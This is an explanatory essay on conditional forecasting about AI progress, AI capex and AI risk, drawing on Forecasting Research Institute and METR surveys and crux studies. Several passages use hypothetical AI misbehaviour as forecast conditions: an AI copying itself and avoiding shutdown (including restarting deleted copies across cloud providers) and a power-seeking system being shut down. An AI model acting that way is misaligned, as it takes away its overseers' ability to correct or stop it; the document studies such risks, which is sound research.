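# Conditional forecasts about AI progress and investment when the fundamentals are disputed

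## What a conditional forecast says, and what is disputed about AI

A conditional forecast is a prediction that applies only if a stated condition holds. In "If oil reaches $150 a barrel next year, inflation will exceed 5%," the "if" part is the condition (X) and the rest is the outcome (Y). An unconditional forecast of the same outcome, such as "Inflation will exceed 5% next year," takes every possibility into account, including that X fails. Economists use both kinds, and central banks often want to know how prices or employment would develop if interest rates or oil prices followed a particular path.

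Conditional forecasts are useful in arguments about artificial intelligence because people disagree about the fundamentals, meaning the facts that are supposed to drive progress and financial returns: what AI systems can do, how much customers will pay for them, what margins the sellers earn and how long the equipment lasts. Someone who expects AI progress to stall and someone who expects it to speed up will give very different forecasts of economic growth in 2035, but they may agree on what growth would be if progress sped up.

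### The "if" of logic and the "if" of probability

In textbook logic, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false. This definition is acceptable in mathematics, but under it a forecaster could build a perfect record from conditions that never occur, because the statement is true whenever X is false, whatever Y is. For example, "If AI systems run every company in 2027, the moon will turn green" is true if AI systems do not run every company in 2027.

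A conditional probability avoids this. P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", is the probability of Y among the possible futures in which X holds:

P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X), provided that P(X) is greater than zero.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) gives an example in which the two readings have very different probabilities. Suppose you are 90% sure that Sue will not get a job offer, and your conditional probability that she declines, given an offer, is only 10%. The logical statement "if Sue gets an offer, she will decline it" then has a probability of 91%, because it is true in the 90% of futures without an offer and in the 1% in which she gets one and declines it.

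The philosopher Frank Ramsey described the probabilistic reading in the 1920s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals* reproduces the passage, in which two people argue about "if p, then q" while both are unsure whether p is true. They add p hypothetically to what they know and argue about q on that basis. If p turns out false, their degrees of belief become void, so neither person was right or wrong. Ramsey added that the question loses its ordinary meaning for anyone who is certain that p is false. This limits the method, which can help two people who put different odds on p but does little for someone who gives p no chance.

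A conditional forecast of 40% means that Y has a 40% chance on the supposition that X happens. It does not mean that the sentence "if X then Y" has a 40% chance of being true, because David Lewis proved in 1976 that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary sentence has a probability of being true that always equals P(Y|X). One can check the forecast against Y only if X happens. The forecast also doesn't imply that X would cause Y, since the two may simply tend to occur in the same futures.

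### Two forecasters who disagree about the condition

The law of total probability connects the conditional forecasts to the unconditional one:

P(Y) = P(Y|X) × P(X) + P(Y|not-X) × P(not-X)

Ines and Karl are two invented forecasters. Let X be "by the end of 2030, AI systems do most of the research work at a leading AI company" and let Y be "the US economy grows by more than 8% in at least one year before 2036". Both think Y has a probability of 0.40 if X holds and 0.03 if it does not. Ines gives X a probability of 0.10, and Karl gives it 0.60.

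| | Ines | Karl |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| P(Y\|X) × P(X) | 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.040 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.240 |
| P(Y\|not-X) × P(not-X) | 0.03 × 0.90 = 0.027 | 0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012 |
| P(Y) | 0.067, about 7% | 0.252, about 25% |

Ines thinks that out of a thousand possible futures, X holds in 100. Y happens in 40 of those and in 27 of the other 900, for a total of 67.

The gap of 18.5 percentage points between Ines and Karl comes entirely from their disagreement about X. It equals the difference between their probabilities for X (0.50) multiplied by the difference that X makes to Y (0.37). Evidence about AI research, rather than growth theory, would therefore bring them closer. A newspaper that printed only the bottom row would mistakenly report a deep disagreement about economic growth.

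Reading "if" as the logical conditional would make matters worse. Ines would give "if X then Y" a probability of 94% and Karl would give it 64%, even though they agree on how likely Y is if X happens. Ines would seem more confident that X would lead to Y only because she doubts X.

Agreement on the unconditional forecast can also mislead. Suppose a third forecaster, like Karl, puts X at 0.60, but thinks that Y has a probability of 0.10 with X and 0.02 without it. Her unconditional forecast is 0.068, or about 7%, which is practically the same as Ines's, but the two disagree about nearly everything behind that number.

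The same arithmetic can help one person work out what they think. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an expert who first puts the probability of an outcome at about 10%. The expert then estimates the probability of a related event, and the probability of the outcome with and without that event. Combining these estimates gives 13%. The difference shows that the first answer did not fit the expert's other beliefs, though it does not prove that the second is better. When two people each break a question down this way, they can see whether they disagree about how likely the related event is or about how much it affects the outcome.

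Ines and Karl could also make a called-off bet, which is a bet on Y that is cancelled, with a refund, if X does not happen. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used the example of a bet that a card will be a king if it is a club. If the card is from another suit, nobody wins or loses. The fair price of such a bet is the conditional probability, and a construction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows why by building the bet from two ordinary tickets. The outcome ticket pays $1 if X and Y both happen, and Ines values it at 4 cents. The refund ticket pays 40 cents if X does not happen, and she values it at 36 cents, which is 40 cents times her 0.90 probability for not-X. Her total is 40 cents. Karl values the outcome ticket at 24 cents and the refund ticket at 16, so his total is also 40 cents, even though he and Ines disagree about how likely X is.

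If X comes true and Ines and Karl learn nothing else, both should give Y a probability of 40%. In practice they will also learn other things, such as how X came about and what it cost, and these may give them good reason to choose a different probability.

### What is lost when the condition is dropped

People often quote the conditional number and leave out the "if". How much this misleads readers depends on P(X). It hardly matters when the condition is 99% likely, but Ines gives hers a 10% chance, so readers would think she puts the probability at 40% when her overall estimate is 7%.

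A prominent forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) falls between these cases. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and others, and also surveys superforecasters, people with a documented record of unusually accurate forecasts. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives results from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in the survey, a commercially available system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

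The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert answered 80%. It then asked when this would happen, if it happened. The experts' median answer was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The median date of 2050 applies only if the panel reaches agreement this century, so "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is a poor summary. Multiplying the 80% chance of agreement this century by the 50% chance that, if it happens, it comes by 2050 gives about 40% by 2050. The same method gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional forecast would pass 50% between 2050 and 2065. These figures are only rough illustrations, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, possibly from different people, and multiplying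 medians need not give the median unconditional forecast. The forecast event is also a panel vote, which might come some years after the system itself, or before a system that outsiders would accept as AGI.

A scenario is a description of a possible future that serves as a condition, often without a probability attached. Readers like scenarios because they are concrete, but a single figure for a scenario ("in the fast case, growth is 6%") gives neither the probability of the scenario nor the range of outcomes within it. *Conditional Probabilistic Population Forecasting* (Sanderson, Scherbov and colleagues, 2004) showed that population forecasters can supply the range by forecasting a distribution of outcomes under each scenario. An unconditional forecast also requires a probability for each scenario.

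### Three disputes that recur

Most public arguments about the future of AI mix up three questions: how capable the systems are and will become, how a given level of capability would affect the economy, and whether revenue will repay what companies are now investing.

People who expect fast progress in AI capability have grown somewhat more confident. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind a quantitative model of AI progress called the AI Futures Model, reports that their expected dates "got slightly shorter". One of their milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects slower progress, with a date of 2050 and a one-in-five chance of no agreed AGI this century. Part of this gap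 comes from different definitions, since a system could replace programmers long before it outperformed professionals in every other office job.

The panel's shorter-range forecasts offer some evidence about which side is closer to the truth. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. The median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a model that managed 3.1 hours. That suggests the panel was too cautious about this benchmark, though software tasks are a narrow part of what its definition of AGI demands. Forecasters have also changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) records the forecasts of named people. Only one of them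 moved to an earlier date during 2025, but everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. These shifts are a reason to make claims about the economy conditional, so that they still hold when forecasts change again.

People would still disagree about AI's economic effects even if they agreed about its capabilities. Some expect that AI able to automate AI research would speed up its own improvement, and that the resulting systems would transform the economy. Sceptics reply that firms adopt new tools slowly and that the tasks machines cannot do will limit the gains from automating the rest. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute put questions of this type, conditional on several hypothetical developments, to 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters. Such a small pilot cannot settle much, but it did separate the effect of a capability from the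 chance of achieving it.

The institute's 2026 panel did not make that separation. It rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, experts gave a 35% probability to level 8 and 35% to levels 9 and 10 combined. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the average expected level in 2026 was 8.06 for experts and 7.25 for the general public. Because the question was unconditional, readers cannot tell whether a member of the public who answered "7" doubts that capable AI will arrive or expects it to arrive and change little. Economists' opinions have been scarcer, but a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) and academic co-authors has now gathered forecasts from 69 leading economists, as well as from AI experts, accurate forecasters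 and the public.

The dispute about investment concerns capital expenditure (capex), here mostly on data centres and chips. Klein (2026) calculates in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* that US business investment in computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, about double its 2009–2024 average. Pessimists doubt that sales can catch up with this spending. IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs* reports that the economist Jared Bernstein considers a bubble probable because he puts the industry's revenue at under $300 billion a year and the revenue it needs at $2–3 trillion. The Tribune's *AI investment cycle may have peaked, Jefferies warns* (2026) summarises a report by the investment bank Jefferies, which thinks the spending cycle may have peaked or at least entered a correction.

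Optimists point to demand. Asianet Newsable's *UBS Raises AI Spending Forecast To $1.4 Trillion In 2027* reports that UBS raised its forecasts of AI capex in November 2026, citing accelerating cloud revenue and growing advance orders for computing capacity. UBS expects delays and consolidation among weaker firms more than a general collapse. Surveys offer some support to both optimists and pessimists. In PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026), 52% of fund managers expect at least one of the largest data-centre operators to announce a spending cut within six months, while none of 180 executives at large US companies planned to cut their own AI budgets. These results are compatible because the fund managers were judging the companies that build the capacity, while the executives, who answered some months earlier, were describing their own spending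 on using it.

Someone can expect AI to become more capable and still doubt the returns on investing in it. UBS would reassess its spending forecasts if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing power that AI needs, so technical progress of this kind could weaken the case for building more data centres. People who are uncertain about returns can also make definite forecasts. In the November discussion where Bernstein called a bubble probable, Paul Krugman was unsure whether there was one, but predicted that if a bust came within two years, the White House and Congress would fail to agree on any fiscal response. Jason Furman, the third economist present, would not rule out a bubble and declined to predict what President Trump would do.

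## Choosing a condition that would change someone's mind

Ines and Karl, the two invented forecasters, could trace their disagreement about economic growth to one question because their condition happened to be the thing they disagreed about. Most other conditions would have helped them less. If they had picked "a leading AI company releases a new model next year", both would have given it a probability near 100%, and neither would have changed their forecast when it came true.

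A condition should be uncertain to at least one party. It should also be settled well before the outcome is, since a condition that nobody can check until 2034 comes too late for an argument about growth up to 2035. And it has to bear on an outcome that the parties dispute. Whether a chatbot will beat a chess grandmaster by 2028 may be uncertain and easy to check, but the answer would be of little use to someone forecasting GDP. In practice these requirements conflict, because near-term events usually provide little information about what happens decades later.

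*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes two events that could serve as the condition. In one, AI systems complete software projects of several weeks on their own, and in the other, AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. The report, which language models mostly drafted under human direction for the research organisation RAND, recommends that government planners treat such observable events as triggers for reassessment, because either one would undermine the assumptions behind slow forecasts of AI progress.

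### How much an answer is worth

Value of information measures how much a forecaster expects to learn about Y by finding out whether X happens. One version uses variance, which for a yes-or-no event with probability p is p × (1 − p). Variance is largest when p is 0.5 and falls to zero when the forecaster is certain.

Suppose a forecaster gives X a probability of 0.3. She gives Y a probability of 0.20 if X happens and 0.05 if it does not. Her unconditional forecast is

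P(Y) = 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.095

and the variance of Y is 0.095 × 0.905, or 0.0860. If X happens, the variance becomes 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.1600. If X fails, it becomes 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. She expects the first with probability 0.3 and the second with probability 0.7, so the average variance after she learns the answer is 0.0813. Learning X removes 0.0047 of the original 0.0860, which is about 5.5%. The same result comes from a single formula:

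share of variance removed = P(X) × (1 − P(X)) × [P(Y|X) − P(Y|not-X)]² / [P(Y) × (1 − P(Y))]

X makes Y four times as likely, but Y still wouldn't happen in 80% of the futures with X, so most of her uncertainty comes from other things. If X happens, she will be less sure about Y than she is today, because 20% is closer to an even chance than 9.5% is. Learning whether X happens reduces her uncertainty only on average across the two possible answers.

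A dramatic condition can score low on the formula if it is improbable. Suppose the same forecaster gives an event a 1% chance, and learning that it happened would raise her probability of Y from 9.5% to 50%. Learning whether it happens removes only 1.9% of the variance, about a third as much as the less dramatic condition, because she expects it not to happen.

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a Forecasting Research Institute study, measures uncertainty with entropy instead of variance. It expresses the expected reduction in entropy as a percentage of the maximum possible reduction, which would come from learning whether Y happens. The example above scores about 7.9% on this scale. Entropy gives more weight than variance to changes among very small probabilities, and this affects some of the study's results.

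Either way, the number measures how much a person expects an answer to change her mind, not whether she would be right to change it.

### Informing one person, or narrowing the gap between two

Learning whether AI systems come to do most of the research at a leading company would remove about 20% of the variance in Ines's growth forecast and about 17% in Karl's, which makes the question moderately informative for each of them. It would also close the gap between their forecasts entirely, because both would move to 40% if AI systems came to do most of the research and to 3% if they did not.

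Conversely, a condition can change two people's forecasts without narrowing the gap between them on average. Suppose two other people, Ana and Ben, both give some condition a 50% chance. Ana puts Y at 30% and Ben puts it at 10%, a gap of 20 points. With one answer, Ana would move to 40% and Ben to 18%, a gap of 22 points. With the other, Ana would move to 20% and Ben to 2%, a gap of 18 points. The average gap would still be 20 points.

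This holds for any numbers, because a consistent forecaster's current probability for Y is the weighted average of the two probabilities she would hold after learning whether X happens. If two people agree on how likely X is, they use the same weights, and any narrowing of their disagreement after one answer is offset by widening after the other. A condition can bring two people closer on average only if they disagree about how likely it is, and that disagreement accounts for some of their disagreement about Y. The best place to look for a condition that would settle an argument is therefore among events on which the two sides would bet against each other.

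McCaslin and colleagues call their two-person measure the value of discrimination. It is how much two people disagree now minus how much they would disagree, on average, after learning whether X happens. Since the two may put different odds on X, the average uses a compromise between their probabilities. If the value is negative, they should expect to disagree more after learning the answer.

### Finding conditions by interview

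Forecasting researchers have spent far more effort on making forecasts accurate than on choosing what to forecast. The conditional-trees project, which ran from May 2022 to October 2023, was an attempt to choose questions systematically. A conditional tree is a diagram that starts from a person's current probability of some distant outcome, branches at earlier events, and shows how the probability would change along each branch. The outcome in this project was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, defined as the world's population falling below 5,000.

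The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and 3 superforecasters. The experts were not a cross-section of their field. Thirteen of them put the risk of extinction above 10%, and the researchers added the superforecasters partly to represent people with low estimates.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer explained conditional trees, mentioned a $1,000 prize for producing one of the best questions, and asked for the interviewee's current probability of extinction. After discussing what was driving the risk, the interviewee brainstormed events that were at least 10% likely to happen by a given year, typically 2030, and would greatly raise the probability of extinction. The interviewee chose the best event, or combined several, added detail, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it happened. They repeated this for later years, usually 2050 and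 2070, while the interviewer drew the tree on a shared screen.

The researchers acknowledged that they had failed to ask how likely each event was, a probability they needed to calculate the value of information. They also found that interviewees tended to propose dramatic, improbable events despite the 10% threshold. The standard years worked badly for people with short timelines, so interviewers began letting them choose their own.

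A team that included the interviewers turned the interviewees' ideas into 75 questions with explicit criteria. Eight superforecasters, all sceptical about extinction, then gave estimates, spending about a minute on each question. Five colleagues who knew the concerned experts' opinions well stood in for them in this round. The researchers used the results to choose questions for a longer survey. In that survey, the superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question, and 11 concerned experts each answered three or six questions.

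The quick round filtered questions poorly for the experts. As a check, the researchers had included a question drawn at random from those both groups had placed in the bottom half. That question, about AI systems making purchases on their own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030.

For comparison, the superforecasters also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the 13 interview questions they rated scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due to settle by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative. A difference this large would arise by chance about 2.5% of the time if the two sets were equally informative. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but that result was not statistically significant. The table gives some of the scores, as percentages of the maximum possible value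 of information.

| Condition | Origin | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response does little to reduce the risk | Interviews | 6.34% | not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems block many people's access to money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interviews | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interviews | 1.68% | 0.64% |
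| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI system that has sought power | Interviews | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that passes tests of alignment | Interviews | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Before 2030, an AI passes a demanding version of the Turing test | Platform | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| Before 2040, machines match human intelligence | Platform | 0.14% | 4.19% |

(Alignment here means that an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended.)

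It is not surprising that the interview questions did better, because people on forecasting platforms mostly choose questions that interest them for their own sake, and nobody had selected the ten popular ones for their bearing on extinction. The judges were also the same seven or eight sceptics throughout, whose average estimate of the risk was 0.25%, compared with 16.8% among the experts.

Individual scores are fragile too. Most of the 3.55% score for AI systems that block access to money or voting comes from one superforecaster, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Those answers score 25% of the maximum, but measured by variance they would remove only about 5% of the uncertainty. No difference between any two questions in the main survey was statistically significant, so the study supports the general approach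 much better than it supports any particular ranking of the questions.

The best condition also depends on the outcome being forecast. The question about deep-learning revenue was worth 1.68% to people thinking about extinction. It would probably be worth much more to someone asking whether AI companies will earn back what they spend on data centres, while the chance of a power-seeking system might hardly matter to that person.

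Several conditions together can be more informative than any one alone. In a follow-up, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of four highly rated conditions. Compared with their current estimate, they judged extinction 10.7 times as likely if all four came true and 0.3 times as likely if none did. Their average estimate of the overall risk had meanwhile risen from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of the seven had roughly quadrupled theirs. McCaslin and colleagues could not say whether recent events or working through the combinations had caused the increase.

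### Why two camps found so little that would bring them together

A second project looked directly for conditions that would narrow a disagreement. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Eleven people concerned about AI risk and eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing online and in video calls. They looked for cruxes that would be resolved by 2030. A crux is a question whose answer would noticeably change a person's view or narrow a disagreement.

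Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median estimate among concerned participants fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the median among sceptics rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change not to the debate but to the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

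One of the best cruxes was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. A positive finding would worry the sceptics, who distrusted theoretical arguments but were willing to respond to demonstrations, while a negative one would reassure the concerned group because years of progress would have passed without the dangers they expected. For the median pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, learning the answer was expected to narrow a gap of 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points, or about 5%.

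At least half of each group did have some question whose answer would give them 5–10% or more of the information they would get from learning whether the catastrophe happens. The Forecasting Research Institute illustrates this with a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks a crux has a 20% chance of happening. Her forecast would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it did not. But the two groups' best questions were mostly different, so an answer that changed one group's forecasts would often have left the other's unchanged. The concerned group wanted to know about alignment and research on it, while the sceptics were more interested in lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful power-seeking.

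The groups' main differences also concerned events long after 2030, which a question that resolves in 2030 can test only weakly. Both groups thought it very likely (88% and 90%) that by 2100 AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, so the arrival of such systems could not explain their disagreement. They disagreed about what would follow. Asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant answered 2045 and the median sceptic 2450. Their forecasts of a severely bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% in the concerned group and 30% among the sceptics.

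The two groups also had deeper differences. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust arguments with several theoretical steps. No single event before 2030 would show which starting point is better. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement, because the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

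The Forecasting Research Institute adds that people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would settle the matter, because if one existed, they would already disagree less. Ines and Karl are a counterexample, but the claim is plausible for people who have argued for weeks, since they have had time to find the easy cruxes and compare evidence on them.

One of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Such a question may work well for forecasting opinion, but it is a poor crux because it doesn't identify the evidence that would persuade the peers. And if everyone waits for their peers to change their minds first, the change may never happen.

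Rosenberg (2025) has since published the project in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Participants' views converged only slightly, which isn't especially unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scientists who had worked with their opponents. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds, which is progress that a change in one probability would not capture.

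Participants in both of the institute's projects gave most of their answers in 2023, so the figures are evidence about how to find conditions, not a measure of what informed people now think about AI risk.

### A condition that nearly closed one gap and left another open

In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of AI forecasting experts and superforecasters that dealt more directly with AI progress and its economic effects. They first asked participants whether automated research would make AI improve three times as fast, and then what such an acceleration would do to society, which made the first outcome the condition for the second question.

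METR defined the acceleration using effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. The growth in effective compute between two models is the factor by which the older model's developers would have had to increase their computing power to match the newer model with the algorithms of their time. If the newer model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. A threefold acceleration meant that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

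The experts gave this a median probability of 20% and the superforecasters 8%. Both groups then supposed that AI systems had outperformed human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month. On that condition the medians were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

Nearly all of this movement came from the superforecasters, while the experts' median hardly changed, perhaps because they already expected success on month-long projects or because it would add little to their case. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration. The published medians support this only if the AI systems succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that both groups gave success a 30% chance. The superforecasters' overall forecast of 8% and their forecast of 18% after success would then imply about 4% after failure. The experts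 would stay near 20%, so the gap would widen to about 16 points. Group medians need not combine in this way, and the groups may well have put different odds on success. But a condition that would bring two sides closer if met can still move them further apart if it isn't, so a survey should ask about both cases.

Two other conditions worked less well. One was that AI would exceed human scores on RE-Bench, METR's set of research tasks that take about a day. Neither group found this significantly informative, since many participants already expected it by 2027. The other was that a panel of experts would agree that AI could replace human researchers. The participating experts thought a threefold acceleration would then be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

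The gap on social effects was far larger. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. When asked to suppose that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions, which did not close the gap. Raising two estimates by the same proportion widens the gap between them in percentage points. If estimates of 18% and 0.5% both doubled, the gap would grow from 17.5 points to 35.

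So the two groups could nearly agree on what month-long research projects would mean for AI progress and still disagree about what faster progress would mean for everyone else. This is more useful for arguments about AI and the economy than a general finding that experts and superforecasters disagree. It suggests that better measurements of AI's research ability, though valuable, would leave much of the economic dispute unresolved. The evidence is tentative because there were only 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

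Part of the remaining gap may come from how the groups interpreted the condition. In their written explanations, the experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply AGI. The superforecasters were split on this, and they also doubted that AGI would soon change energy use, because of physical limits and human intervention. The groups therefore disagreed partly about which future the condition described and partly about what would happen in that future. A follow-up could separate these disagreements by asking each group how likely AGI is given the acceleration, and then what social effects they expect with and without AGI.

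The same thing happened in the conditional-trees study. When asked to suppose that no aligned AGI would exist by 2070, the concerned experts judged extinction 1.5 times as likely on average as they had originally, while the superforecasters judged it 0.8 times as likely. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters pictured a world with no AGI of any kind, which would be safer than one with misaligned AGI.

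A condition can also be evidence for both higher and lower risk. An accident caused by AI is a sign that the technology is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting. Experts in the conditional-trees study judged extinction 1.9 times as likely if AI systems cut many people off from money, voting or travel. When a reader asked about this result, the Forecasting Research Institute pointed to an opposite one from the adversarial collaboration. The concerned group there, which included many of the same people, said that a series of accidents with many deaths or great damage would lower their estimates, mostly because they expected society to respond. Only five experts rated the first question, so the difference may be due to chance, but the two questions also described different accidents.

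Even a strong crux can be read in two ways. Another reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what an AI system would have to do to count as able to resist being shut down in the question about dangerous capabilities. It might only need to rent space from several cloud companies and restart copies of itself whenever someone deletes one. Or it might have to break into secured private computing clusters, which the reader thought would take a team of human engineers.

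## Writing the condition and the outcome so that they can be settled

The reader who asked what an AI system must do to count as resisting shutdown had found a gap in the resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether an event has occurred. If two forecasters interpret a question differently, their probabilities are for different events, and each can later choose the interpretation that suits them. A conditional forecast needs rules for both the condition and the outcome, because the outcome can't count for or against the forecast until someone has settled whether the condition was met.

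Even experienced question writers often write questions that cannot be settled. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) reports that Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions, cancelling them without scoring anyone. If the condition and the outcome each had an independent 8% chance of being faulty, about 15% of conditional questions would have at least one faulty part.

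### Turning a phrase into a rule

Suppose someone claims that AI companies will cut their spending if AI shares crash. The writer of the forecast has to define "crash" with a threshold, such as a 40% fall, and a starting point, which could be the record closing price or the highest price at any moment of trading. The writer also has to decide whether a ten-minute dip counts. Both the condition and its threshold work best when they are chosen so that the parties would bet against each other.

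The time window needs a start date as well as an end date. Bosse and colleagues built a system in which AI agents write forecasting questions. One question was whether at least three US states would pay to keep national parks open if a federal shutdown "occurs between October 15 and December 31, 2025". A shutdown had already begun on 1 October, and it is unclear whether one that continues into the window "occurs" in it. Either "begins" or "is in effect" would have been clear. Deadlines can also be too tight to test anything. For example, questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months almost always resolved as No.

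The next decision is which data source will settle the forecast, and news reports are risky even for simple facts. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, went public in November 2026. Richter (2026), in *Fear Erupts, AI Stocks Tank, but so Do Gold, Silver, Cryptos*, gives the offer price as $85 and reports that the shares dipped below it on Friday 20 November. The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) gives $83 and dates the first fall below it to the following Tuesday. If a forecast were conditional on Anthropic trading below its offer price by 20 November, the condition would be met according to Richter, but the forecast would be void according to the Irish Times. Naming the company's final prospectus as the source for the offer price would prevent the dispute.

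The source also has to publish the number. When an expert carefully checked 100 of the AI-written questions, three had to be annulled for lack of data. The government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the permitted sources had never published the figure for the other two. A lack of news reports can also mislead. It is good evidence that no war has begun, but weak evidence that the US Treasury has not added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The AI agents that Bosse and colleagues used to settle questions got the sanctions question wrong because they found no reports and answered No. For obscure events, the criteria should point to the official register.

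Someone must then interpret the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power, whose rules counted him as out if something prevented him "from fulfilling his duties". Read literally, that might include being stuck in a lift for half an hour. On the prediction market Kalshi, a staff member with good judgement decides such cases. On its competitor Polymarket, approved users propose an answer, others can challenge it, and holders of a crypto token vote on disputes. An employee can use common sense but may seem arbitrary, while a vote is more open but gives power to people who may have money on the result. The parties should choose a method before they know who will benefit.

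The condition must also be settled before the period covered by the outcome begins. Suppose AI companies cut their spending in March and this makes their shares crash in May. If the forecast lets both events happen at any time that year, the result would count in favor of the claim that crashes lead to cuts, although the cuts came first. It would be better to look for a crash in the first half of the year and measure spending in the second.

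Finally, the writer needs a rule for incomplete or disputed results. If the condition fails, the forecast is void, as in a called-off bet. If nobody can tell whether the condition was met, the forecast should also be void, but the forecaster should record the reason, because a forecaster with many unsettled conditions is writing bad questions. The writer also needs a rounding rule for near misses. If the threshold is 40%, a fall of 39.6% should count as a No.

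### A measurable proxy or a panel of experts

A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people care about, such as a test score for scientific ability. Its result is clear but may not reflect the thing it stands in for. Experts can judge the underlying question directly, but they may disagree, and forecasters then have to predict the experts' opinions as well as events.

METR's pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute used a formula to define the threefold acceleration and a panel's agreement to settle whether AI could replace researchers. Even with a precise formula, people can picture different futures, as they did when they disagreed about whether the acceleration implied AGI.

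The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study that relied on proxies. The study asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the annual risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, and it rose to 1.5% on the condition that AI matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

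Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model, they found that it matched a group of top-performing virologists by April 2025, months after the survey. The institute thinks AI has probably also met another of the study's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological risk.

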